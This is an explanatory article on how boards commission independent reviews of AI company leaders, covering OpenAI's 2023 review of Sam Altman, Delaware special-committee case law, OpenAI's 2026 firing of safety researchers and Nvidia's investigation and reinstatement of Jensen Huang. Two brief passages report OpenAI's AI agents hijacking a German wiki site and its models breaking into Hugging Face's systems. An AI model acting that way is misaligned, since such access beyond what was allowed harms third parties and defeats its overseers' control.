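# Independent investigations into the conduct of AI company leaders: how they are commissioned, scoped and judged

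## What an independent review is, and how OpenAI came to need one

An independent review is an investigation of an executive's conduct by outsiders, usually a law firm, who report to the company's directors rather than to the executive. A board orders one when someone has questioned an executive's honesty or behaviour and the directors cannot establish the facts themselves, or suspect that others would not trust their findings. Companies and universities used such reviews well before AI developers did. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, hired the law firm WilmerHale after its board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and agreed to reinstate him four days later. The board of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, opened an investigation concerning its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 and had not finished it by early December.

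A board of directors oversees a company's management, appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Most directors work part-time and learn much of what they know about the company from the chief executive. Their strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive, which an American board can normally do at any time without giving a reason. An employment contract may fix the severance pay but rarely prevents the dismissal. WilmerHale concluded that OpenAI's directors had acted within their "broad discretion" in removing Altman, according to the summary that OpenAI published. Nvidia offered no explanation when Huang briefly resigned in November 2026, as the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 noted in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).

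When three directors took over at OpenAI in late November 2023, Altman was back in his post, but nobody had withdrawn the previous board's public accusation against him. That board had kept its reasons to itself, and two of the three directors had not been on it when it made the accusation. They could ask Altman or the departed directors, but each side had an interest in a different answer.

Lawyers and scholars quoted in *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (Bloomberg Law, 2023) disagreed about what an outside review would achieve. James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, thought it would help the new board make credible decisions. Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, said it felt "more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees. Jason de Bretteville, who advises boards, said a board that has investigated can answer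 anyone who later accuses it of doing nothing. One review can serve all of these purposes, but a reviewer needs time and freedom to establish the facts, and directors who want to restore calm need a result soon.

### Why candour matters at an AI developer

Every board depends on truthful information from management. At an AI developer, people outside the company depend on it too, because they have few other ways to learn how its models behaved in testing or what went wrong after release. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, described how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months and disclosed nothing until independent researchers made the incident public. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer disclosure standards. The episode shows how much the public's knowledge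 of safety incidents depends on what a company's leaders choose to reveal, though it is not evidence about any one executive's honesty.

Inside the company the dependence is more direct. In *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*, the nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) argued that even the most careful legal structure is worthless unless directors do their duty, and that a chief executive who is not transparent obstructs them. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, gave much the same reason for the decision in a post they quote: "our decision was about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company." On this view, a board can have grounds to act without identifying any particular harmful decision by an executive, because it has lost the means of finding out. Aprill and colleagues thought that, if press accounts were right, the directors had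 behaved responsibly whether or not they had judged Altman correctly. They wrote within weeks of the events, relying on public reports, and had no access to the evidence.

### Five kinds of inquiry

An independent review is one of several ways to find out what an executive did. These methods differ in who decides what to ask and whether anyone has to answer.

| Inquiry | Who controls it | Power to compel evidence |
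|---|---|---|
| Management's own inquiry | Executives, through company lawyers or staff | None in law, though employees who refuse may lose their jobs |
| Special committee with outside counsel | A few directors | The same hold over employees and company records; none over outsiders |
| Regulator's investigation | A public official | Legal orders to produce documents or testify |
| Lawsuit | The opposing parties, under a judge | Demands for documents, and testimony under oath |
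| Journalism | Reporters and editors | None |

Companies ordinarily have management investigate suspected misconduct by staff, which can leave outsiders with little evidence to judge by. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company said it had found a pattern of violations of its rules on handling information, but it did not disclose the specifics. The three replied in a public letter that they had leaked nothing to the press and had done nothing improper in their dealings with METR, an outside research firm that OpenAI had asked to audit a security incident. Korbak said that the company had given him its reason only orally, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR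 was his job. Readers have these two accounts but none from a neutral party who has seen the evidence. When the chief executive is the one under suspicion, this method fails entirely, because everyone who would conduct the inquiry works for him.

When some directors are involved in the matter under investigation, the board usually hands it to a special committee of a few directors who are not. The committee hires outside lawyers who answer to it. It can open the company's files and tell employees to cooperate, but former directors, former employees and business partners may decline.

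Regulators can compel a company to cooperate. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General used the state's consumer-protection law to demand documents from OpenAI about an incident the month before, in which the company's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. That investigation concerned safety, not an executive's honesty, but *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) shows what regulators can demand. It required OpenAI to produce every draft of each relevant document and name every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing. If a document no longer existed, OpenAI had to identify who had destroyed it, when and why.

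A regulator, however, investigates only possible violations of the laws it enforces. During WilmerHale's review, the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating whether OpenAI had misled its investors, as GZERO Media reported. Whether Altman had been honest with his directors was a separate question, and few others could have forced an answer. According to Aprill and colleagues, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, could act to protect its charitable purposes, and ousted directors might be able to sue. They found it unclear who else had the right to bring a claim, and they expected small budgets to limit what regulators could do.

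Lawsuits put witnesses under oath, but courts decide only the questions they must. In Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, the company's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered no, according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Daily Sabah reported in *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* that the case ended on a time limit before jurors reached the merits, so no verdict settles whether her account is right.

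Journalists cannot compel anyone to cooperate, but they may interview more people than the lawyers do. Karen Hao's book on OpenAI drew on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI executives and employees, according to 中国企业家杂志. WilmerHale conducted "dozens" of interviews, but it also read more than 30,000 documents with the company's cooperation, which no reporter could expect.

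### Attorney-client privilege

Boards also choose lawyers for this work because of attorney-client privilege, which lets clients refuse to give courts and opponents their confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice. In a board's review the client is normally the company or the committee, so the executive under investigation cannot decide what happens to the lawyers' report. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so an opponent may be unable to obtain a lawyer's memo about an email but can still demand the email. A company must also disclose that it is withholding papers. The Alabama Attorney General required OpenAI to list each document it held back, with its date, author, recipients and the basis for the claim. A company can lose privilege by sharing privileged material with outsiders, which lawyers call waiver. That gives it a reason to publish little, and de Bretteville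 told Bloomberg Law that publicising the findings of an internal investigation is generally not in a company's interest. But Park said that a company under regulatory scrutiny would seem to have something to hide if it stayed silent.

### From removal to review

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019, when it needed billions of dollars for computing power, it created a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit's board. It capped what investors could earn, at 100 times their money in the first round, and investors and employees signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their own stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission (OpenAI, 2019). By 2023, six directors controlled a business with a reported value of $80 billion to $90 billion. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation,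 still appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed the other two, Altman and Greg Brockman, from the board. The four were Toner, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel, and Sutskever told him he was fired. OpenAI (2023) announced that a "deliberative review process" by the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the directors in their work. The announcement included no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman, who also lost the chairmanship, was to stay on as an employee but quit.

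The directors held out through the weekend. On Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, while Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who followed them. On Monday 20 November employees, including Sutskever, signed an open letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned. By the end of the day 747 of 770 had signed, as The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

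Much of the letter, which Neowin printed in full in *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, was about the board's competence, but the employees also complained that managers had asked the directors many times for specific facts and "you have never provided any written evidence". The near-unanimous support for the letter is hard to read as a judgement on Altman's candour. Two signatories knew some of the board's grounds. Sutskever had taken part in the removal, and Murati, the first to sign, had earlier reported problems with Altman's management to the board, according to 中国企业家杂志. The rest had seen no written evidence, according to the letter, and many had money at stake. Aprill and colleagues remarked that the protest might have meant more from people with no interest in cashing in on the company's valuation.

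Shear made the first promise of an outside investigation that same Monday. He pledged to hire an independent investigator within 30 days, Reuters reported in *OpenAI's interim CEO pledges probe into Altman's exit, reform management* (2023). The investigator would examine the entire process and "generate a full report", as quoted by Silicon UK in *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe*. Under that plan, the interim chief executive would have chosen the investigator, but Shear left the job before he could carry it out.

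On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Altman did not return to the board. In messages to staff on 29 November, Altman and Taylor confirmed the new arrangement, and Taylor promised an independent committee to oversee a review of recent events. CNN (2023) reported that Altman publicly acknowledged "real misunderstandings" with directors and said he welcomed the review.

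Taylor and Summers formed the committee themselves. They interviewed several law firms and on 8 December retained WilmerHale, where partners Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin led the work. By then Altman had been back in charge for more than a week.

OpenAI announced the result of WilmerHale's review on 8 March 2024. The firm had found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman, returned Altman to his seat and elected three more directors. It also set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers and tightened its policy on conflicts of interest. The Sunday Post noted that the company published a summary of the findings but not a full report. The old board had agreed to reinstate Altman on 21 November, before the review began, so the committee did not have to decide whether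 to do so. It recommended that the full board endorse the earlier decision.

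## Who commissions the review and how its independence is tested

Most boards order a review because an accusation has become too public to ignore. The accuser may be a shareholder with a lawsuit, an employee or a newspaper. At OpenAI it was the previous board. Directors then have to choose who will judge the executive, and many of them work closely with that executive or took part in the events.

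### Appointing the committee and its lawyers

The full board creates the committee, names its members and decides how much power to give them. Newly appointed directors often fill the seats (Myers, 2009, *The Decisions of the Corporate Special Litigation Committees*). They had no part in the earlier events, but they may owe their board seats to the person under investigation. Some committees can act on their conclusions without further approval, while others only advise. OpenAI's committee only advised, but its members, Taylor and Summers, held two of the three seats on the board it advised.

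The committee then hires its own lawyers. The company's usual firm is a poor choice because it takes instructions from management and will want to keep that work. The company normally pays whichever firm the committee picks, so the other work a firm has done for the company, or hopes to get, is a better guide to its independence. When two directors of the software company Oracle investigated their chief executive in 2002, they hired the law firm Simpson Thacher. According to the judge's opinion (Strine (2003), *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation*), the firm had done a modest amount of work for Oracle about six years before. It had also billed another company, where one of the accused directors sat on the board, about $62,000 for past advice and less than $50,000 for other work. The shareholders who were suing did not object. The two directors charged $250 an hour, less than they could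 earn elsewhere, and offered to give up the money if the court thought it compromised them. OpenAI's summary does not describe WilmerHale's earlier work or anyone's pay.

The lawyers' reporting line also matters. If they brief the chief executive or the company's in-house lawyers, the subject of the review may learn what witnesses have said. OpenAI says WilmerHale briefed the committee several times on its progress and conclusions. Reporting to the committee is proper, and courts expect committee members to be closely involved. Oracle's committee met its lawyers thirty-five times, for a total of eighty hours, and its members took part in the interviews with the accused directors. But frequent briefings also let committee members steer the work during the review, so it matters who they are and how they were appointed.

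### The test in Zapata

A board's review of its chief executive's honesty doesn't need court approval, but Delaware courts do examine a similar process, the special litigation committee. Shareholders who believe that directors have harmed a company can sue them on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. Because the claim belongs to the company, its board may try to end the case. Directors who are defendants can hand that decision to a special litigation committee made up of directors who are not being sued.

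The rule comes from *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981), a Delaware Supreme Court case in which a shareholder had named every director as a defendant. Four years later, four of them had left the board. The rest appointed two new outside directors, formed a committee with only those two as members and made its decision final. The committee concluded that the lawsuits were harming the company and should end. A lower court held that directors had no power to end a case in this way. The Supreme Court held that they did, but it would not accept a committee's conclusion without reviewing it.

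A judge asks whether the committee's members were independent, acted in good faith and had reasonable grounds for their conclusion. *Kaplan v. Wyatt* (1984) restated the rule that the company must prove all of this and that the shareholders may obtain some evidence to contest it. Even if the committee passes this test, the judge may go on to decide whether dismissal serves the company, and can refuse it. The court feared that directors who judge other directors may think "there but for the grace of God go I" and sympathize with them without realizing it.

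New York's judges examine a committee's independence and the adequacy of its investigation but do not review its conclusion, Myers noted, while Iowa's supreme court refused to defer to such committees at all.

*Zapata* offers only a point of comparison for a review like WilmerHale's. A litigation committee decides whether a lawsuit is worth pursuing, and the court's list of relevant factors includes public relations and employee relations as well as law (reproduced in slides from the University of Delaware's Weinberg Center, 2024). A committee may therefore abandon a sound claim because winning would do the company more harm than good, whereas a review of honesty is supposed to establish what happened. But both depend on directors who are willing to condemn someone they work with.

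### Oracle and the Stanford professors

Four Oracle directors, including chief executive Larry Ellison, sold shares in January 2001. Ellison's sales brought in more than $894 million. On 1 March the company announced that it had missed its forecast, and the share price fell 21 per cent in a day. Shareholders alleged that the four knew when they sold that the company would miss its forecast.

The board gave two directors who had joined after the share sales full power to pursue, settle or drop the claims. Hector Garcia-Molina chaired Stanford University's computer science department, and Joseph Grundfest was a Stanford law professor and a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their lawyers interviewed seventy witnesses, and the two professors cleared all four directors in a 1,110-page report.

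Strine's only ground for refusing to end the case was independence. The report had mentioned that one of the accused, Michael Boskin, was also a Stanford professor, and that another, Donald Lucas, had given the law school $50,000 in stock after Grundfest made a speech at his request. It had omitted that Boskin once taught Grundfest, and that Lucas had given Stanford $4.1 million of his own money and chaired a family foundation that had given $11.7 million. It had also omitted that Ellison was discussing a $170 million scholarship programme with Stanford in the year the two professors joined Oracle's board, and that they had been recruited mainly by Lucas, with Boskin's help.

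The committee replied that both professors had tenure, that neither had to raise money for Stanford and that none of the accused could dominate or control them. Strine agreed about control but thought it was the wrong test. Under that test, he pointed out, a wealthy and strong-willed man could investigate his own brother. He asked instead whether anything substantial, including friendship or loyalty to a shared institution, would stop a director from deciding with only the company's interests in mind. He also thought that accusing a colleague of serious wrongdoing was harder than turning down a colleague's proposal.

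Strine's concern was that these ties would have been on Grundfest's mind, even though someone in his position might have been harsher on an old teacher to avoid looking partial. He did not find that the professors had acted in bad faith or been lenient. The committee argued that it had not known about many of the donations, but this lowered Strine's confidence in it because it should have looked. He did not decide whether the report's conclusions were reasonable, because even a reasonable report could not make up for doubts about the people who had signed it.

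The ruling was stricter than most. Strine conceded that it was hard to reconcile with some earlier decisions, and Dallum (2009) noted that judges rarely refuse these committees' requests. In *In re Baker Hughes, a GE Company, Derivative Litigation* (2023), the judge found flaws in a one-member committee's work but accepted its conclusion after hearing that member testify in person. Oracle's committee had chosen not to offer live testimony. In a case about the used-car seller Carvana, the Delaware courts accepted the work of a two-person committee that had investigated for seven months and reviewed more than 100,000 documents.

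Two other Delaware cases come closer to OpenAI's situation. At HealthSouth, a healthcare company, the committee's chairman declared in a press release that the chief executive had not acted with guilty knowledge, before the committee had investigated. The court refused to pause the shareholders' lawsuit for that committee. At the office-rental company WeWork, control changed hands while one committee was pursuing a lawsuit, and the board then set up a new committee, which tried to end the lawsuit. The judge applied a test much like *Zapata*'s and refused to let it do so because it had not shown that its investigation was reasonable, according to the law firm Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Zapata To Assess New Board*.

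### Shear's investigator

OpenAI's first plan would have failed the *Zapata* test because the investigator would have answered to a chief executive. In the post that announced the plan, Shear (2023) wrote that the company had handled Altman's removal "very badly". He added that he had checked the board's reasons before taking the job and that they did not include a specific disagreement about safety. So Shear, who was going to choose the investigator, had already published opinions on part of the subject and owed his job to the removal.

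Shear held the job for only about 72 hours (Chloe Taylor, 2023, *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman's replacement*). He had not promised to publish the investigator's full report, and he warned readers not to expect all of the company's internal communications to become public. OpenAI later released only a summary, which disappointed many people but did not break Shear's promise.

### OpenAI's committee by the same yardstick

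The arrangement that replaced Shear's was better. Directors chose the lawyers, and the committee members, Taylor and Summers, had taken no part in the removal. D'Angelo, who had voted for it and was an obvious witness, was not on the committee.

How the two men joined the board is more troubling. OpenAI announced Altman's return and the new board as a single agreement. Altman was a party to it, so his future investigators took their seats on terms he had accepted. This only partly resembles Oracle, where an accused director did the recruiting, because OpenAI's old directors also had to accept Taylor and Summers. When two opposed sides agree on a judge, each has some protection against one who favors the other.

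The other half of the bargain, Altman's return, may matter more to the review's independence. Taylor and Summers joined a board that had just taken him back, at a company where nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. If they had found that he deceived the directors, they would have put that settlement at risk. Strine doubted that even tenured professors could ignore the feelings of a donor to their university, and OpenAI's directors had to consider the company's survival. Reinstating Altman made it much easier for the committee to clear him than to fault him, though it was not a premature verdict of the HealthSouth kind, since the committee could still have recommended against him.

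In *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, the blogger thezvi wrote that Altman had got Summers and Taylor to look only at narrow claims of possible crimes instead of his earlier conduct as a whole. thezvi was paraphrasing the investigation and is hostile to Altman, and OpenAI gave a very different account. It said that the committee had provided the "resources and authority necessary" for a comprehensive review, and that WilmerHale had examined issues it identified itself as well as those people had raised with the old board. The lawyers also concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. Altman's supporters are unlikely to have asked for that finding, so it is the best public evidence that the firm was not just writing what they wanted.

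In a Delaware court, the committee would have had to prove its independence, and what OpenAI published would not have been enough. The company's announcement did not name the committee's members or list their ties to Altman, Microsoft or other investors. At Oracle, the most damaging facts were missing from a report of more than a thousand pages, and came out because shareholders could demand documents and question the professors under oath. Outsiders have to take Taylor's and Summers's independence on trust, though none of this is evidence that either was biased.

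### How often committees clear the accused

For a long time, most legal scholars believed that all committees exonerated their colleagues, in which case a committee's make-up would hardly matter. The law professor James Cox found about twenty reported cases in 1982, and in all but one the committee had opposed the lawsuit. By 1988 he had counted forty-four, still with only one committee in favour of pursuing the claims.

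Myers instead looked for committees by running word searches through the documents that companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission from 1995 to 2004 and reading each filing that came up. He found 106 committees at 103 organisations. For 97 of them, the filings disclosed a decision, the earliest from 1993 and the latest from 2006.

| Committee's decision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
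| Dismiss all claims against everyone | 58 | 60% |
| Settle at least one claim and pursue none | 29 | 30% |
| Pursue at least one claim | 10 | 10% |

Committees therefore tried to end the whole case about six times in ten, far less often than Cox's figures implied. To explain the difference, Myers considered whether committees had changed since the 1980s or the earlier samples were skewed. His data showed no statistically significant trend over time. A skewed sample seems likely, because a committee that wants a dismissal has to ask a judge, and contested requests produce the published opinions that Cox counted.

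Myers's categories make the committees look somewhat better than they should, because a case counted as a settlement even if the committee settled one claim with one defendant and dropped everything else. The settlements still brought companies meaningful sums, and the median recovery was large where committees had pursued claims. A committee's wish to dismiss a case did not usually decide the outcome, since most of the lawsuits ended in settlement. In a later case at the restaurant chain El Pollo Loco, which Justia summarises, every defendant but one settled while the judge was still considering the committee's request for dismissal.

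These figures may not apply well to a sitting chief executive. Myers warned that companies which disclose more may also have more conscientious committees. The filings did not reliably identify the committee members or the defendants, so he could not test whether closer ties between them led to more leniency. He also cited a 2004 textbook by Arthur Pinto and Douglas Branson, who wrote that no committee had ever recommended continuing such a lawsuit against officers still in their posts. If they were right, the committees that pursued claims mostly pursued people who had already left. The argument has continued since. The subtitle of *An Empirical Study of Special Litigation Committees*, by Krishnan, Davidoff Solomon and Thomas, begins "Evidence of Management Bias".

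### An inquiry run by management

OpenAI used a much simpler procedure for the three safety researchers it dismissed in the autumn of 2026. It acted on an internal investigation, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). OpenAI itself made the accusation, gathered the evidence, judged it and imposed the penalty. The company defended its decision and called the matter a "breach of trust" in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers dispute the charge and accuse OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

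In both this case and Altman's in 2023, OpenAI said it could no longer trust someone and published no examples. Altman's case went to outside lawyers, who also questioned his accusers. Few companies would go that far over an ordinary dismissal, and no rule required OpenAI to do so. But this dismissal was not quite ordinary, because the three researchers had been dealing with METR during its audit. Management had an interest in what METR learned, whether or not that interest affected how management judged the researchers.

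The three researchers bypassed management and addressed their open letter of 8 October to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which relayed reporting by TechCrunch. CNBC described the recipients as board members and safety committees. The researchers wrote that communications about the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI answered the next day that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Its directors had the power to ask outside lawyers to check management's findings, but it is unclear whether they did. The company's public defence relied on its own investigation.

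## Whether the executive stays in post while the review runs

Once a board has hired lawyers to investigate its chief executive, it has to decide who runs the company during the review. The executive can stay, take leave or resign, and a board that has already removed him can reinstate him before the review ends. The choice affects how freely witnesses talk, how steadily the company runs and what the directors can still do in response to the findings.

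Leaving an executive in post keeps the business steady and avoids penalizing him for something nobody has proved. But he still decides the pay and promotion of many of the people the lawyers want to interview. A board can forbid retaliation and tell him to keep away from the investigation, but some employees will still think it safer to say they remember very little. The directors can dismiss him at the end, though this is awkward if they defended him during the review.

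The great advantage of leave, which Uber's chief executive took in 2017, is that the executive can still either return or depart. An interim leader can keep the company running but may hesitate over large decisions that a returning executive could reverse. Witnesses are only a little freer to speak than if the executive had stayed in post, because they know the executive may return.

Resignation helps witnesses who still work at the company the most, because the executive they are describing no longer has power over them. But the lawyers may find it harder to question him, since he can decline an interview unless he has promised to cooperate. Directors may also lose interest in the result once they no longer have to decide whether to keep him. If a permanent successor has taken over, the board cannot easily reinstate the old chief executive, even if the report clears him.

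Reinstating the executive before the review ends is hardest on witnesses. Anyone who spoke frankly in his absence works for him again, and anyone the lawyers have yet to interview can see that the board favours keeping him. The company regains its leader, but if the review finds against him, the directors can dismiss him only by reversing a decision they have just made in public.

Nvidia's board went through three of these arrangements in fifteen days.

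### From confidence to resignation

According to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), the case began with press reports that US officials suspected that someone with whom Huang had had a relationship was working for Chinese intelligence, but Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. Hanson noted in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback* that no public evidence shows Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence. China has dismissed the allegations.

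On Sunday 8 November 2026, Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation that a committee of independent directors would oversee with help from outside lawyers. In the same statement, the directors said they had "confidence in Jensen and his leadership team" and "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. They therefore gave an opinion on the main question the same day they announced the investigation. HealthSouth's committee lost a Delaware court's trust after its chairman did something similar, though Nvidia's statement came from the full board rather than the committee. The directors also had a practical reason to say something reassuring, since the stock market would open the next morning. That day, Huang apologised to employees for personal misconduct and promised to cooperate fully with the investigation, in an email that the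 company released as *A Message to Our Company*.

Two days later the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US Attorney in New York, and his firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. Nvidia's one-sentence announcement did not describe what they would examine.

Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director when the lawyers had hardly started their work. The board accepted his resignation on 11 November, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator. Neither the filing nor the Nvidia press release of 12 November gave a reason. Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the company's first chair. The shares fell 12 to 14 per cent at the open but were down about 4 per cent by midday, according to press figures collected in Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia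 names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026).

Jones gave a reason in a call with investors on 17 November, saying that Huang had resigned voluntarily after the disclosure of personal behaviour "inconsistent with the company's code of conduct". Hanson wrote that in the days before the resignation, the press had reported further relationships, including one with an executive who reported to Huang.

### From refusal to reinstatement

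On the morning of that call, Huang wrote on X that he would be honoured to return if the board thought it best. Jones answered that evening that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Jones refused to take questions about the resignation or the investigation, and that none of the eight analysts on the line asked any. The board had already hired a search firm to find a successor.

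By then Huang had powerful supporters. Elon Musk said he had signed a petition for Huang's return. President Trump, who had first proposed Apple's Tim Cook for the job, was telling reporters that he "would not mind" seeing Huang back. Three directors still supported Huang, according to a Semafor report relayed in *‘We’ve got this’* (Dina, 2026). Jones, however, had described the board's acceptance of the resignation as unanimous.

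On 23 November, six days after Jones's refusal, Nvidia announced that the board had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang as president, chief executive and director. After "a series of discussions and meetings" with him, the directors were "satisfied with respect to Mr. Huang's candor and ability to lead NVIDIA". Input from "senior levels of the United States government" had also made them confident that his return posed no national security risk. Jones would remain chair, and the committee's investigation would "proceed to conclusion" with Huang's support. Trump said he believed his intervention had been crucial (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*).

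### What the committee is investigating

On both 8 and 23 November, the company tied the investigation to reports that Huang "has been the target of a foreign intelligence effort". That wording presents him as a possible victim. A committee that kept to it would ask who had approached him, what they wanted and what they got, but would not have to ask whether he had told the directors what they needed to know or had broken the company's rules. The board did promise to "examine all available information", but that promise covers the evidence to be examined rather than the questions to be answered. Wachtell may have wider instructions that Nvidia has not published.

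The resignation made this gap easier to see. Jones cited the code of conduct as the reason for it, but the description of the investigation did not change. The publicly stated reason for Huang's departure was therefore outside the investigation's publicly stated subject, and Nvidia has not announced any other review to cover it.

Nvidia gave export controls to a different committee, which it announced a few hours before the call on 17 November. US law restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and lawmakers suspect that middlemen smuggle them there. The new standing committee oversees the company's policies on national security, export controls and trade risk, and meets at least quarterly. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, with Stephen Neal and John Dabiri as members. It supervises compliance from now on, and its announced duties do not include establishing what happened in the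 past.

The subjects of permanent supervision and the one-off investigation overlap here, although it makes sense to separate the two. The person in the press reports once worked for a Singapore company that US authorities are criminally investigating over suspected diversion of Nvidia's technology to China, according to Lichtenberg. It falls to both committees to ask whether the relationship affected any sale, and neither has publicly done so. Huang told senators on 3 December that he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them.

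His return also changed who supervises compliance inside the company. Under the 17 November plan, the export-control and national security teams would report to the new committee and, for daily business, to Kress as interim chief executive. For daily business, they presumably now report to Huang instead. The board has begun looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to another committee of directors, which should let at least one senior official raise concerns without going through Huang.

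Nvidia's statements about the investigation do not name the directors who are running it. The company says they are all independent, but it applies that term to directors with long ties to Nvidia. Five of the ten directors have served for more than eight years, the limit that Nada Kakabadse, a governance professor at Henley Business School, recommended to Huamani and Chan. Three of those five, including Jones, joined in 1993. Neal, the lead independent director, is chairman emeritus of Cooley, Nvidia's longtime law firm. The directors avoided the most obvious conflict by hiring Wachtell instead of Cooley.

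The vote of 23 November is a bigger problem than any of these ties. The board was unanimous and the committee's members sit on it, so unless some of them abstained, the directors investigating Huang voted to reinstate him before their own lawyers had finished.

### What the board could know by 23 November

Wachtell had been at work for thirteen days, whereas WilmerHale took three months at OpenAI. According to the announcement, the board based its view of Huang's candour on conversations with him. The announcement doesn't mention a briefing from the lawyers, though they may have told the directors what they had found so far, since a law firm can read a great many emails in thirteen days.

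Such conversations let directors see whether an executive answers directly and whether his story holds together. But they cannot tell from his answers alone what he has left out. For that they need documents and accounts from other witnesses, which it was the committee's job to collect.

The company also did not explain what it meant by candour. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, a senator asked Huang whether he had misled the board. He replied that he had not volunteered the relationships to the directors or the company, and that the board had not asked him about them directly until recently, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. The board's statement is consistent with this testimony if the directors meant that he was frank with them once they asked, but it is much harder to reconcile if they meant that he had told them what they needed to know all along.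 Directors may forgive an executive's silence, but the announcement would have been more informative if they had said they were doing so.

The board had better reason to rely on others for national security questions, because intelligence agencies know things that no law firm can find out. But the government's "input" might mean an assessment of the evidence or just a wish to see Huang back. Six days before the reinstatement, Reuters had reported that the agencies were still trying to establish the person's ties to Chinese intelligence and what information might have reached Beijing (published by AsiaOne in *Nvidia chair says the board will not rehire Huang as CEO*, 2026).

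Huang testified that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to give the board assurances about his return. It is still unclear what those officials knew or what they told the directors. On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. This gives the board some support, but an executive can withhold information from his directors without breaking the law.

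### The case for bringing him back early

Huang had run Nvidia for 33 years. Analysts told Reuters that his departure put the company's ability to carry out its plans at risk because he had controlled its chip plans, customer deals and relations with Washington. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chair, said that if the board did not bring Huang back, it should at least not hire an outsider, because Nvidia was "too complicated". A long vacancy would have been expensive for a company with billions of dollars in commitments to suppliers, cloud companies and AI startups.

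Fairness also counted in his favour, because nobody had publicly shown that he had leaked anything. Intelligence agencies may take years to settle a suspicion, or may never settle it, and a chief executive cannot wait that long. It was the directors' job in any case to decide whether the behaviour he had admitted disqualified him, and they did not need a law firm to confirm that it had happened.

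The board itself had created another difficulty with waiting. Jones ruled out Huang's return on 17 November, which was also before the committee had reported. If the search had quickly produced a permanent successor, a report that cleared Huang would have come too late to help him. People who object to the reinstatement because it came before the findings should object to the refusal for the same reason. The directors could have left Kress in charge and announced that they would not decide about Huang until the committee reported.

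Nvidia appears to have been coping without Huang. Revenue for the latest quarter had more than doubled to $115.8 billion, but that quarter ended on 25 October, while he was still in charge. The forecast is better evidence because Nvidia issued it without him. It was $130 billion for the next quarter, more than analysts expected, and the shares rose 4.5 per cent in late trading. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, thought that Huang's departure would affect nothing in the near term. Kress told investors that employees had "diverse opinions" about the change but that it was "business as usual". One good week proves little about the next few years, but it suggests that the board could have taken a few months for a review.

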